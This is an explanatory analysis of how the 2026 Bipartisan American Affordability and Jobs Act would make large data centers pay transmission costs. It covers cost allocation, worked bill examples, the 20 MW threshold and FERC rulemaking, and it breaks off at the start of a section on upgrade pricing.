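# Grid costs and large data centers in the 2026 US Senate permitting bill

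## How grid costs reach electricity bills

On November 19, 2026, the US Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which mostly concerns permits for energy and infrastructure projects but also aims to make large data centers pay for the grid upgrades needed to serve them. The House agreed, and President Trump signed the bill on December 3. Geman (2026), in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, expects the lobbying to move to the federal agencies that must carry out the law, with data center payments among the disputed points. These provisions raise the questions of how much of the cost of serving data centers other customers pay through their electricity bills, and how much of that a federal rule could remove.

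### What a household pays for

Power plants generate electricity, high-voltage transmission lines and substations carry it over long distances, and a local distribution network of poles, wires and transformers delivers it to homes. Some very large customers, such as heavy industry, take power directly from the transmission system. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity* (2026), the retail rate is the sum of generation, transmission and distribution costs, plus any other costs the utility's regulator has approved, such as bill assistance for low-income customers.

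Transmission is the smallest of the three costs, averaging 13% of the total, compared with 58% for generation and 29% for distribution, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents utilities owned by local governments. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Residential electric bills in Hawaii and Connecticut* (2025) puts the average household bill at $144 a month in 2024, so transmission would account for about $19 of it. The agency gives a residential price of 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2024 and forecasts 18.2 cents for 2026, which would raise the transmission part to about $21 if the household's consumption and the split stayed the same.

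These figures are rough. The 13% is a share of overall electricity costs, not household bills specifically, and it varies by utility. If the share is similar for households, a rule that removed all transmission costs from their bills would reduce the average bill by only a little more than a tenth.

### How big a data center is

Engineers give a data center's size in megawatts (MW), a unit of power, and usually mean its peak demand. The average US home used 36.1 million Btu of electricity in 2020, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Monthly household site electricity consumption in the United States* (2025). That is about 10,600 kilowatt-hours a year, or an average draw of 1.2 kilowatts. Running nonstop at full power, a 20 MW data center (the reported threshold in BAAJA) uses as much electricity as about 16,500 homes, and a 1,000 MW, or one-gigawatt, data center uses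 as much as about 830,000.

Comparing a data center to a number of homes works for energy used over a year but is less accurate for peak demand, which planners build transmission to meet. A home draws far more than 1.2 kilowatts on a hot afternoon with the air conditioning on, so the same data center is equivalent to fewer homes at peak.

By current standards, 20 MW is small. *Federal Transmission Pricing Volume 2* (Meyer, Kershaw and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that "large" data centers used to range from roughly 50 to 200 MW, and counts at least 16 gigawatt-scale projects that developers planned, as of October 2025, to bring online in 2026 and 2027. Whether a project is large also depends on the utility that serves it. The paper describes a Michigan cooperative with a historical peak demand of about 17 MW that expected roughly 1,000 MW of new large load by 2029. Even a 20 MW data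 center would more than double the cooperative's historical peak demand.

Data centers now use between 4% and 5% of US electricity, according to *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry. *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026) gives roughly 4.5% and adds that researchers expect data centers to make up more than 40% of the growth in demand over the next five years. This growth causes most of the argument over bills, because new demand requires new lines.

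Forecasts for 2030 are higher and much wider:

- EPRI gives 9% to 17%. The low figure assumes that most projects now under construction, and a quarter of those in advanced planning, are running by then. A middle case of 13% assumes all of the projects under construction, three-quarters of those in advanced planning and a tenth of those in early planning.
- The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) gives 11.8%, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. Its model works up from data on planned shipments of computing equipment.

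The two methods give similar results, which is somewhat reassuring. But both start from what companies plan to build or buy, so widespread cancellations would make both inaccurate.

### Who sets the charges

The federal government and the states share regulation of the electricity system. Under the Federal Power Act of 1935, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, which are sales of power to companies that will resell it. States regulate most of the rest, including retail rates and local distribution. State public utility commissions regulate privately owned utilities, while local governments usually oversee municipal utilities and members usually oversee cooperatives.

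Much of the country also has grid operators, called regional transmission organizations (RTOs) or independent system operators (ISOs), which run regional transmission systems and power markets under FERC's supervision. PJM, in the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, is the largest. The Northwest, Southwest and Southeast have no such operator, and the operator of the main Texas grid is mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction because its wholesale market lies within one state.

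Meyer, Kershaw and colleagues, in *Federal Transmission Pricing*, warn that there is no bright line between the federal and the state side in practice. The outline is clear enough to follow the money, though, and it starts with a number called the revenue requirement. This is the yearly sum that a utility may collect to cover its costs and earn an allowed return:

*revenue requirement = operating costs + taxes + depreciation + (allowed return × investment not yet depreciated)*

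Depreciation here means paying back the original investment in yearly slices. The allowed return pays the lenders and shareholders who put up the money.

Regulators then decide who pays the revenue requirement, a process called cost allocation, in two steps. First, FERC approves the transmission owner's revenue requirement and the rules for dividing it among the utilities and other suppliers that use the lines to serve their customers. Second, the state regulator divides a utility's transmission charges and other costs among rate classes, which are groups of retail customers, such as households, who pay under the same price schedule.

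Grid operators use several formulas for the first step. The simplest for a large regional line is the load ratio share, under which each area pays in proportion to its part of the region's demand at a set moment, such as the monthly peak. For a smaller local line, the area where the line stands usually pays the full cost. Other formulas charge areas based on estimates of whose power flows over a line or who benefits from it. PJM divides half the cost of its largest reliability lines by load ratio share and the other half by estimated power flows.

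### One dollar, from the utility to the bill

Meyer and colleagues' presentation includes a simplified region with three zones. A new regional line is under way, and a 1,000 MW data center is about to connect in Zone A. One utility serves Zone A. The example does not cover household bills, so the figures below for the utility's finances and customers are assumptions, chosen to be plausible and easy to follow.

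1. **The utility spends one dollar on the regional line.** It does not bill the dollar at once. Suppose the line lasts 40 years, the allowed return is 7.5%, and taxes and upkeep come to 2 cents a year. In the first year the dollar adds 2.5 cents of depreciation, 7.5 cents of return and those 2 cents to the revenue requirement, or 12 cents in all.
2. **The FERC-approved formula divides the 12 cents among the zones.** In Meyer and colleagues' example, Zone A pays 70%, Zone B 10% and Zone C 20%. The Zone A utility owes 8.4 cents.
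3. **The state regulator divides the 8.4 cents among rate classes.** If households make up half of the utility's peak demand and the regulator follows peak demand, households as a class owe 4.2 cents.
4. **The utility spreads the 4.2 cents over household bills.** For a single dollar nobody would notice. For a $100 million line the household share is $4.2 million a year, and if the utility has 600,000 households, each pays $7 a year, or 58 cents a month.

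If the $100 million had gone into a local upgrade inside Zone A, each Zone A household would owe $10 a year and the other zones would pay nothing. The charge falls slowly as the investment depreciates, but over 40 years customers would pay about $3.34 for each dollar invested, before adjusting for inflation. The American Public Power Association (2026) likewise says that transmission costs are largely fixed once a utility has incurred them, unlike fuel costs.

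The data center also pays at step 3, either as a member of an existing rate class or in a separate class for large loads if the state has set one up. But Meyer and colleagues point out that load ratio shares are based on past peaks, so the first division of costs leaves out the new data center. Suppose Zones A, B and C have peaks of 7,000, 1,000 and 2,000 MW, which gives the 70/10/20 split. Once the records include the extra 1,000 MW, Zone A's share rises to about 73%. Until then, customers in Zones B and C pay a little more than they would if the new load were counted.

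Rate classes already pay very different prices. In 2025 the average was 17.30 cents per kilowatt-hour for households, 13.41 cents for commercial customers and 8.62 cents for industrial ones, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Factors affecting electricity prices*. Most of the gap between households and industry probably reflects the lower cost of supplying each kilowatt-hour to large customers, rather than a subsidy from households. Large customers take power at higher voltages and need less of the distribution network.

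### Who caused the cost

Regulators and courts judge these divisions by the principle of cost causation, under which those whose demand creates a cost, or who benefit from it, should pay it. This is easy to apply to a short line that serves only one data center. It is harder in the shared network, where a new high-voltage line may be built because of one data center's request but also make the supply more reliable for a million other people. Under the principle, the request is a reason to charge the data center, and the wider benefit is a reason to charge everyone.

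It is also hard to say how much of today's transmission spending data centers have caused. The American Public Power Association attributes a significant share of recent spending to reliability and resilience, including replacing aging equipment, which utilities would need to do anyway. Meyer and colleagues, in their second volume, warn against blaming rising prices on any single driver, since the effects of wildfires, extreme weather and natural gas prices have varied by region and year. A higher bill in a town with a new data center is therefore weak evidence that the data center raised it.

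A large new customer can raise or lower other people's bills. Resources for the Future's *What's Happening to Electricity Affordability in Five Charts* treats the average price of electricity as, in effect, the utilities' total costs divided by total consumption. A new customer adds to both. The transmission charge works the same way, with peak demand in place of consumption. If the revenue requirement is *R* and peak demand is *D*, a new customer that adds *r* and *d* to them changes the average charge from *R/D* to *(R + r)/(D + d)*. The average charge falls whenever *r/d* is less than *R/D*, so existing customers benefit if the new one costs less to serve, per megawatt, than they do on average.

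Suppose the Zone A utility, with its 7,000 MW peak, has a transmission revenue requirement of $280 million a year. The average charge is $40,000 per megawatt a year, and each of the 600,000 households pays about $19 a month for transmission, in line with the national figure above. The 1,000 MW data center then connects to the grid and pays the same average charge.

| | Before | Cheap upgrades ($200 million) | Costly upgrades ($600 million) |
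|---|---|---|---|
| Added to yearly revenue requirement | – | $24 million | $72 million |
| Average charge per MW | $40,000 | $38,000 | $44,000 |
| Data center pays per year | – | $38 million | $44 million |
| Existing customers pay per year | $280 million | $266 million | $308 million |
| Change for each household per month | – | about $1 less | about $2 more |

If upgrades are cheap, the data center pays more than the costs it adds, and the difference helps pay for existing lines. With costly upgrades, it pays $44 million toward a yearly cost of $72 million, and other customers cover the remaining $28 million, which is called a cost shift. The break-even point is an upgrade cost of about $333 million. These figures assume averaged pricing, in which all users share the cost of upgrades. Charging the data center for its own upgrades would change both columns.

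Meyer and colleagues argue in their second volume that new load need not raise rates and can lower them if data centers locate where the grid has room, planners choose cost-effective expansions, and the newcomers pay an appropriate share. Their sponsors include Americans for a Clean Energy Grid, which campaigns for more transmission, so one would expect them to stress the hopeful case. The arithmetic supports their claim that rates can fall, but the outcome depends heavily on those conditions. They also note that the cost of an upgrade may enter rates before the data center draws its full load. In those months the added cost falls on the existing 7,000 MW of load alone, and even the cheap upgrade raises bills.

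## What the Senate bill requires of data centers

BAAJA is nearly 500 pages long. Its official purpose is "to reform the federal environmental review and permitting processes, and for other purposes", according to a bill tracker from Americans for a Clean Energy Grid, or ACEG (2026). The bill also directs FERC to make large data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need, lets states use that money to lower other customers' rates, and requires utilities to report sales to data centers separately.

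That outline comes from summaries by sponsors, consultants and reporters. The summaries differ on whether data centers must cover only transmission costs or other electricity costs too, and on whether savings for other customers are required. The statute's wording will settle some of these questions, and FERC will have to settle the rest in its rule.

### Transmission costs or all electricity costs

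Four senators introduced the bill on September 30: Republicans Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia and Mike Lee of Utah, and Democrats Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island. Their joint release, the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich, Lee, Capito, and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, said that data centers would have to pay for "all of their associated transmission costs". Heinrich's fact sheet, which the committee released the same day as *Heinrich Outlines How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act Will Deliver Cheaper Energy*, repeated the phrase and contrasted the requirement with "a voluntary structure", probably meaning the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a nonbinding White House initiative.

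By November the descriptions were broader. Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, cited a newer Heinrich fact sheet and wrote that large data centers would have to cover "both their electricity costs and the grid upgrades needed to serve them". After the Senate vote, Heinrich spoke of a "fair share of electricity and grid costs". The Associated Press report on the vote, published by ABC News as *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026), also said data centers would pay for the energy they use.

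Generation makes up a much larger share of electricity costs than transmission, so a rule that covered both would apply to more than five times as much money as a rule that covered transmission alone.

The narrower reading, that the bill covers only transmission costs, is probably right. *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) describes a change in what utilities charge data centers for transmission service. Its $55 billion estimate of payments covers only transmission costs, and Heinrich's office was still citing it after the Senate vote. Heinrich's earlier GRID Savings Act also dealt only with transmission, according to Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's ratepayer protection pledge*. States, not FERC, set the retail rates through which most customers pay for generation. Congress could change that, but the sponsors would probably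 have advertised such a large transfer of power from the start.

"Electricity costs" may therefore be loose wording for the federal transmission charge plus whatever states add. It could also mean only that data centers must pay for the power they use, which they already do. Neither explanation is certain, because the sponsors could have broadened the clause between September and November.

### How the duty reaches a data center

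Edwards describes an instruction to FERC, and Goggin and colleagues describe a duty on utilities. The two accounts are compatible because FERC does not bill data centers itself. The statute would probably lead to a FERC rule, which would affect the utilities' transmission rates and, through them, the data center's bill.

The last step is legally awkward because states normally decide which retail customers pay a utility's transmission charges. Latitude Media warned that Heinrich's earlier bill would reopen "sticky jurisdictional questions" of this kind, and BAAJA probably would too.

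The summaries are also consistent with more than one formula. In the earlier Zone A example, a 1,000 MW data center that needed cheap upgrades added $24 million a year to transmission costs but paid $38 million under averaged pricing. If the law made it pay only for its own upgrades, it would pay $14 million a year less, and other customers would have to make up the difference. Goggin and colleagues write that utilities must charge data centers more, which suggests that the law avoids this result. A formula could avoid it by charging the higher of the two amounts, or by adding the cost of upgrades to the ordinary transmission charge.

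Rhodium Group's *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts*, an analysis of the September version, describes the protection differently, saying the bill "explicitly prohibits charging non-data center customers for data center costs". Such a ban alone would be a weaker protection, because it would keep a new data center from raising other people's bills but would not require the data center to help pay for existing lines.

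### Who gets the money

Goggin and colleagues write that utilities must use the extra money to reduce other customers' transmission charges, while Edwards writes that states could use the revenue to reduce existing customers' rates. Both can be true because the costs pass through two regulators.

In the Zone A example with costly upgrades, averaged pricing shifts $28 million a year in costs from the data center to other customers. If FERC made the data center pay this amount, the utility would have to recover that much less from everyone else. This reduction would be compulsory, but the state regulator would still decide how to divide it among rate classes. Households would save about $2 a month each if they received half, in line with their share of peak demand, and nothing if the regulator gave the whole sum to commercial and industrial customers.

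This interpretation is based on two short summaries. If the statute leaves even the reduction in transmission charges to the states, households are less certain to benefit.

States could also adopt further policies to protect customers, which Goggin and colleagues call the "Ratepayer Protection Floor." These policies set a minimum only in states that adopt them.

| Provision | Who acts | Required? | Described by |
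|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers pay the transmission costs of serving them | FERC, then utilities | Yes | Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee; Goggin and colleagues |
| Data centers also cover "electricity costs" | FERC | Uncertain | Edwards |
| Extra revenue reduces other customers' transmission charges | Utilities | Yes | Goggin and colleagues |
| Revenue reduces existing customers' rates | States | No | Edwards |
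| Ratepayer Protection Floor | States | No | Goggin and colleagues |
| Separate reporting of sales to data centers | Utilities | Yes | Edwards |

### The reporting duty

Utilities will have to report their electricity sales to data centers separately, according to Edwards. This could settle some basic disputes. National figures for data center consumption are estimates. Sales records would give a direct count of the power data centers buy from utilities, and regulators could compare a utility's forecasts with what its data centers later used.

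The records would still omit electricity that a data center generates for itself, and a regulator could infer little about peak demand from annual sales. To check whether a data center pays its share of transmission costs, the regulator would need its yearly consumption, its demand at the peak, and the cost of the upgrades built for it.

### Possible exemptions

A data center must reportedly meet a 20 MW threshold to face the charge. Edwards and Goggin and colleagues mention no exemptions, but three groups of data centers may fall partly or wholly outside the charge.

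**Texas.** A charge that works through FERC-approved transmission rates would not reach data centers on the main Texas grid unless Congress extended FERC's powers.

A duty to pay for "the grid upgrades needed to serve them" fits a new connection or an expansion better than it fits an existing site where the utility finished the upgrades years ago and has already added their cost to the rates everyone pays.

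**On-site generation.** Vincent (2026), in *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers*, expects the Act to affect "behind-the-meter power strategies", meaning plans to generate power on the data center's own side of the utility meter. Edwards quotes an opponent of the bill, Allie Rosenbluth of the environmental group Oil Change International, as saying it "creates a backdoor for fossil fuels to enter the grid through data centers". Both remarks suggest the Act has special terms for such power plants, but neither shows that a data center with its own plant escapes the charge. Most such sites would probably still want a grid connection as backup, and someone has to pay for the lines.

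### From the September version to the law

Goggin and colleagues and Rhodium Group both published on November 2, more than two weeks before the Senate vote. Rhodium Group modeled the version introduced on September 30. Both descriptions apply to the law only if the relevant clauses stayed in the bill. The Associated Press reported that the Senate adopted no amendments from rank-and-file senators, so any late changes came from the sponsors or party leaders. Heinrich continued to use the $55 billion figure, which suggests that the transmission charge was largely unchanged. The House then sent the bill straight to the president, so it must have passed the Senate's text unchanged.

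The rest of the Act mostly aims to speed up construction. It sets new deadlines for federal project reviews, according to Patel (2026), in *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump*. Approved projects will keep their permits "absent extraordinary circumstances, violations of law, or court order", according to the sponsors' release. Heinrich's September fact sheet says the Act strengthens federal power to approve major interstate lines and provides for simultaneous state and federal reviews of transmission applications. It also gives the Bureau of Land Management 60 days to complete geothermal drilling permits. To do this, the Act weakens several major environmental and historic preservation laws, as Treisman (2026) reports in *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk*. Rhodium Group projects that transmission lines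 between regions would be built at nearly triple the average rate of the past decade or more, and that exports of liquefied natural gas would be 8% to 15% higher than without the bill.

The permitting changes also affect household bills. New lines add to the revenue requirement, regardless of who asked for them, although they can also bring in cheaper power. Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat, told DiGangi (2026), in *BAAJA gives federal regulators 'bigger hammer' to break transmission blocks*, that the bill's "cost-sharing elements" were probably its most important part. He seems to have meant how regions divide the cost of new lines among themselves, which is separate from the data center charge. A household could gain from the data center charge and still pay more for transmission if its region builds many new lines.

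### The votes and the opposition

According to Rhodium Group, Senator Joe Manchin's proposal for a broad permitting law lost a Senate vote in 2022, and a bipartisan successor cleared its committee 15–4 in 2024 but never reached the floor. BAAJA passed its first procedural vote on November 9, according to NACo's *U.S. Senate Energy and Natural Resources Ranking Member introduces legislation*, and the full Senate approved it 62–33 ten days later. Fifteen Democrats voted for it, including the party's Senate leader, Chuck Schumer. Two Republicans, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Mike Rounds of South Dakota, voted against it.

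The House passed the bill on December 1. Most House Democrats opposed it, even though renewable energy groups supported it (Geman, 2026, *House sends sweeping energy permitting bill to Trump*). Former party leaders James Clyburn and Steny Hoyer were among the 46 Democrats who voted for it (Chastain, 2026, *House Passes Permitting Reform Bill With 46 Democrats Joining Republicans*). Trump, who had urged Congress to pass the bill, signed it two days after the vote (CBS News, *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law*).

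Most of the reported opposition concerned the environment, Native American tribes and the speed of the process:

- The Sierra Club and the National Wildlife Federation objected to limits on court challenges and to changes in the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to assess a project's effects before approving it.
- Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, said that the changes to historic preservation law would undermine tribal sovereignty.
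- Oregon's two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, were among those who wanted to wait for the next Congress, in which their party will be stronger. The two also pushed for amendments, including a ban on data centers on public lands.

Other Democrats thought no better deal was possible under a Republican president, according to DiGangi's *Permitting reform bill heads to House as Democratic divisions persist* (2026).

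Some critics attacked the bill as a favor to data centers. Rosenbluth called it "a massive giveaway to the data center industry", apparently mainly because it would help developers build fossil fuel plants to supply data centers. Evergreen Action's *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026) rejects that label. The two positions are partly compatible, since a law can raise what a data center pays for transmission and also make its power supply easier to build. The industry might accept that trade, because a delay of several years can cost a developer more than a transmission upgrade.

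### When a rule could take effect

Before the signing can affect anyone's electricity bill, FERC has to turn the instruction into a rule that defines the costs and sets the formula, and utilities then have to change their rates. Edwards gives no deadline for the rule.

FERC also has a great deal else to do. McCarthy (2026), in *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?*, expects big changes at the commission and sees the main question as how it will prioritize the new workload. Judging by Heinrich's September fact sheet, the data center rule will compete for staff with several other tasks:

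- regional and interregional transmission planning that anticipates future demand
- more federal decisions on the routes of interstate lines
- requirements for equipment that gets more capacity out of existing lines, and for automated systems that speed up the connection of new power plants
- access to wholesale markets for small generators and for "virtual power plants", which pool many small devices and run them as one.

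FERC has already done some of the groundwork. In June 2026 it issued "show cause" orders on connecting large loads, requiring companies to defend their current terms or propose new ones. FERC's *Cost Transparency and Customer Protection Initiatives* explains the orders' provisions on costs and customer protection. The companies' responses should give the commission evidence it can reuse, though it will also have to keep the two sets of requirements consistent.

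Past rules give a rough idea of how long a data center rule would take. FERC proposed Order No. 2023, its rule on connecting new power plants, in June 2022 and finished it 13 months later. Order No. 1920, its transmission planning rule, took 25 months from proposal to final version. If FERC proposed a data center rule in mid-2027 and worked at a similar pace, it would finish between mid-2028 and mid-2029. Utilities would then need time to file new rates, and lawsuits could add further delay. The rule would come sooner if the statute set a short deadline or the commissioners gave data centers priority.

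Delay matters because developers are connecting data centers now. In the Zone A example with costly upgrades, other customers pay $28 million for each year the old pricing stays in place. If FERC exempted data centers that connected before the rule took effect, those customers could keep paying part of the cost for decades.

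## Which data centers the 20-megawatt threshold covers

BAAJA's charge applies only to large data centers, and the reported threshold is 20 MW of demand. That number still needs checking against the statute. Edwards and Goggin and colleagues describe the charge without giving a figure, as does *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability*, a memo by Kircher and Cha (2026), two academics who opposed the bill. Kircher and Cha place the data center rules in Section 2107. By their account, part (a) gives FERC procedures and timelines only for transmission costs, and part (b) mostly outlines voluntary steps for states. Their description supports the narrower reading of the charge and suggests that FERC faces a deadline.

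Whether a data center meets the 20 MW threshold also depends on how its demand is measured. A data center that contracts for 25 MW, expects to need 22 MW, and peaks at 17 MW in its first year would exceed the threshold by contract and projection but not by metered use. A metered test would suit this law badly because a utility has to plan upgrades before the data center uses any power. A test based on contracts or projections is more likely, and it would give developers a reason not to request more capacity than they need.

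### Where 20 MW comes from

The 20-megawatt threshold comes from FERC's rules for power plants. Order No. 2003 set procedures for connecting generators larger than 20 MW to the grid, and Order No. 2006, issued in 2005, set simpler ones for smaller generators.

In October 2025 the Energy Department applied the same 20 MW threshold to customers, proposing that FERC regulate how loads above that size connect to the transmission system. The department argued that such connections fall "squarely within" FERC's jurisdiction, although FERC had not historically exercised that authority, according to ENR's *Energy sector debates new US rules*. *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC responded in June 2026 by pressing grid operators to find solutions first.

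Two other measures applied the 20 MW threshold specifically to data centers. Oregon's POWER Act of 2025 required the state regulator to put data centers and cryptocurrency miners above 20 MW in a separate rate class. In February 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the *GRID Act* (2026), which defines a data center by a power demand of 20 MW.

The Energy Department's proposal is the most likely model for BAAJA, since FERC and the industry had already spent months debating it. But Oregon's law is closer to BAAJA in substance, because it concerns what data centers pay.

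The 20 MW threshold seems to have spread by precedent rather than from a calculation of the size at which a data center starts to raise other customers' bills. Such a calculation might not give a single size. In the Zone A example, a 1,000 MW data center raised other customers' bills if its upgrades cost more than $333 million, or $333,000 per megawatt, and the per-megawatt figure is the same at any size. A 10 MW data center on a crowded part of the grid could therefore shift costs to other customers, while a 500 MW one connected where there is spare capacity could lower their bills.

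### Campuses, phases and on-site power

The definition in Heinrich's *GRID Savings Act of 2026*, which he released in August, addresses many of the awkward cases. It covers new or expanded nonresidential loads with a requested or projected peak of at least 150 MW "behind a single point of interconnection", the place where a customer's equipment meets the grid. Loads under common ownership, control or affiliation count together if they are on one site, or on adjacent sites that share electric infrastructure. Phases of one development also count together. On-site generation or batteries do not reduce the total.

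With 20 MW in place of 150 MW, that wording would work as follows.

Two 15 MW buildings with one owner would count as 30 MW if they stood side by side and shared a grid connection, but they would count separately if they were in different towns. The treatment of two neighboring buildings with separate connections is less clear. The language on adjacent sites supports adding them together, but the requirement of a single point of interconnection supports counting them separately, and a developer might pay for a second connection to stay under the threshold. If one cloud company leased both buildings from different landlords, they could still be counted together because of the word "control."

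A campus built in phases would be covered from the start if its plans showed more than 20 MW. Early coverage matters because the utility would sensibly build a substation for the whole campus, even if the first building needed only 15 MW. A developer could try to avoid early coverage by leaving later phases out of its request, but the rule would apply once the added buildings brought the campus above 20 MW.

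Coverage is less certain for a 19 MW site that adds 5 MW. The most natural reading is that the site is covered because its expanded load has a peak of 24 MW. But "requested" demand could also mean only the 5 MW in the new application, in which case a site could grow indefinitely in small steps without being covered. An existing 30 MW data center that never expanded would be outside the definition.

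A 100 MW site with 90 MW of its own generation would count as 100 MW, even if it normally drew only 10 MW from the grid. This is because its generators will sometimes fail, and unless the site has agreed to cut its demand when they do, the grid has to be able to deliver all 100 MW. Heinrich's draft also provides for connections with enforceable operating limits. A site that accepted a 10 MW limit would still be covered, but it would need fewer upgrades and would therefore probably pay less. At the draft's actual threshold of 150 MW, the 100 MW site would not be covered.

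The draft would cover a 25 MW factory because it applies to any nonresidential load. It would also cover a hospital that large, though few are. Both would apparently be exempt from BAAJA's charge, since every summary of it refers only to data centers.

It is unclear whether BAAJA has similar wording on campuses and on-site power. Some carryover is likely because Heinrich helped write both bills, but the negotiators evidently rewrote the definition, since they limited it to data centers and reportedly cut the threshold by more than four-fifths. If the statute does not settle these cases, FERC will have to do so in its rule. The August draft also expressly exempted transmission within the main Texas grid, and BAAJA may do the same.

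A definition based on grid connections would not cover a data center that has no connection. Kircher and Cha warn that the charge could push developers to leave the grid and burn natural gas on site, and that nothing in BAAJA would prevent this. The charge alone looks like a small incentive to leave. In the Zone A example with costly upgrades, the data center would have to pay an extra $28 million a year, or $28,000 per megawatt. If it ran nonstop, that would be about 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly 4% of the average industrial electricity price. Developers who leave the grid are probably more concerned with how long a connection takes, although the charge could change a close decision.

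### A possible exemption for communications

Congress may narrow the definition before FERC starts work. On December 3, the day Trump signed BAAJA, the Senate passed a follow-up bill, S. 5848, by unanimous consent. According to *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026), a post on a climate campaigning blog, the bill would exempt data centers that mainly provide internet or cable access, telecommunications or other communications services. Senate leaders had meant to pass it as a technical amendment to BAAJA. The House was expected to vote around December 8 under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority.

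Earthjustice, an environmental law group that criticized BAAJA, calls the exemption's effect uncertain but thinks the exemption could cover all cloud services, the data centers that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the facilities of the satellite internet service Starlink. It is concerned about the term "information services". In US communications law, this term covers storing, processing and retrieving information via telecommunications, which fairly describes much of what a data center does.

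Senators may have meant the exemption only to protect the buildings that keep phone and internet networks running, which are not the main cause of the growth in demand. Most of these buildings would not need it, because they rarely come near 20 MW. The exemption would most benefit large sites whose owners can argue that the sites mainly provide a communications service.

If the House passes the bill, the meaning of "primarily" will matter at least as much as the threshold. A data center can host websites, store company files and train AI models, and the mix can change from month to month. FERC would have to choose a measure, such as floor space, revenue or electricity use, and check it periodically.

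### Thresholds in other bills

Other members of Congress have proposed thresholds between 20 and 150 MW. Senator Cory Booker's *Power to the People Act* covers data centers above 50 MW, excludes federally owned ones, and lets FERC add criteria to stop developers from evading the definition. Representative Greg Landsman's *H.R. 8033* (2026) also uses 50 MW, measured by aggregate peak demand.

The Ratepayer Protection Act, from Representatives Gabe Evans and Kathy Castor, sets its threshold at 100 MW, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers' Growing Energy Demands*. The bill could originally have applied to any project of that size, but committee leaders limited it to data centers, E&E News reports in *House committee narrows data center energy bill*. Texas, which runs most of its own grid, set a 75 MW threshold in its 2025 law on large loads.

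| Threshold | Bill or rule | Customers covered |
|---|---|---|
| 20 MW (reported) | BAAJA | Data centers |
| 20 MW | Energy Department proposal, 2025 | All large loads |
| 20 MW | Oregon's POWER Act, 2025 | Data centers and cryptocurrency miners |
| 20 MW | GRID Act | Data centers |
| 50 MW | Power to the People Act and H.R. 8033 | Data centers |
| 75 MW | Texas Senate Bill 6, 2025 | All large loads |
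| 100 MW | Ratepayer Protection Act | Data centers |
| 150 MW | GRID Savings Act | New or expanded nonresidential loads |

Public data on how many data centers are above each threshold is incomplete, partly because utilities often keep a customer's demand confidential. BAAJA's reporting requirement will help only a little, because it covers a utility's total sales to data centers and not the size of each site.

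Suppose a hypothetical region has 20 data centers: ten of 10 MW, four of 40 MW, two of 80 MW, three of 120 MW and one of 1,000 MW. A 20 MW threshold covers half of the sites and 94% of their demand. A 100 MW threshold covers a fifth of the sites and 76% of the demand, and a 150 MW threshold covers only the largest site, with 56% of the demand. The real shares will be different, but as long as a few giant sites dominate demand, raising the threshold reduces the number of covered sites by a much larger percentage than it reduces covered demand.

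### A low threshold or a high one

The best argument for a low threshold is that some utilities are small. At the Michigan cooperative that Meyer and colleagues describe, a 150 MW threshold would leave other customers exposed to a project nearly nine times the size of their combined peak demand.

A low threshold is also harder to evade. A developer planning 290 MW could stay under a 150 MW threshold with two separate sites, but would need 15 sites to stay under 20 MW. Evasion would also save less money. At $28,000 per megawatt, a data center just under a 20 MW threshold would save about $560,000 a year, compared with $4.2 million for one just under a 150 MW threshold.

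However, when the utility is large, a low threshold creates work to assign small costs. In Zone A, where peak demand is 7,000 MW, a 25 MW data center would add less than 0.4%. Engineers could spend weeks working out which upgrades it had caused, and the result could be a dispute over a small sum. FERC could reduce this work by setting a standard charge for smaller sites and saving detailed studies for the largest. A threshold that varied with the size of the utility would fit the problem better than either number, but the rule would be more complicated.

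A high threshold concentrates effort on the projects most likely to need new high-voltage lines. It also spares ordinary businesses, and Latitude Media noted that Heinrich's 150 MW threshold would exclude many large loads that are not data centers. This second advantage mostly disappears when a law covers only data centers, because factories of any size are then exempt. That may be why BAAJA's negotiators were willing to set the threshold as low as 20 MW.

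### Data centers only or all large loads

Supporters of a charge for data centers alone can point out that data centers are causing the current problem. They are being added quickly, they often need more power than all but a few factories, and their plans are hard to forecast. Lawmakers may also want to protect manufacturers, which tend to employ more people per megawatt and may be less able to absorb higher electricity prices.

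The data center industry wants the same treatment as other large users, according to E&E News, and the principle of cost causation supports its position. A transmission line costs the same whether it serves a data center or a steel mill. Researchers expect data centers to account for a little more than 40% of the growth in demand over the next five years, so more than half could come from other users. The bill would not protect households from the cost of serving the large factories among them.

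A rule for all large loads would also be easier to apply, because a utility could look at the requested demand without asking how the building is used. The dispute over S. 5848 is an early example of the difficulty with a rule that depends on use. But manufacturers and their unions would have opposed a general rule, and a charge on data centers alone was probably easier to get through Congress.

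## Which upgrades a data center would pay for, and at what price

Once a data center is above BAAJA's threshold, FERC has to decide which equipment the data center pays for and how to turn the cost into a yearly price. In the worked example below, a 1,000 MW data center that needs $1 billion of upgrades pays between $56 million and $165 million a year, depending on the price formula.

### Dedicated lines, network upgrades and regional lines

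A new data center can need three kinds of transmission equipment.

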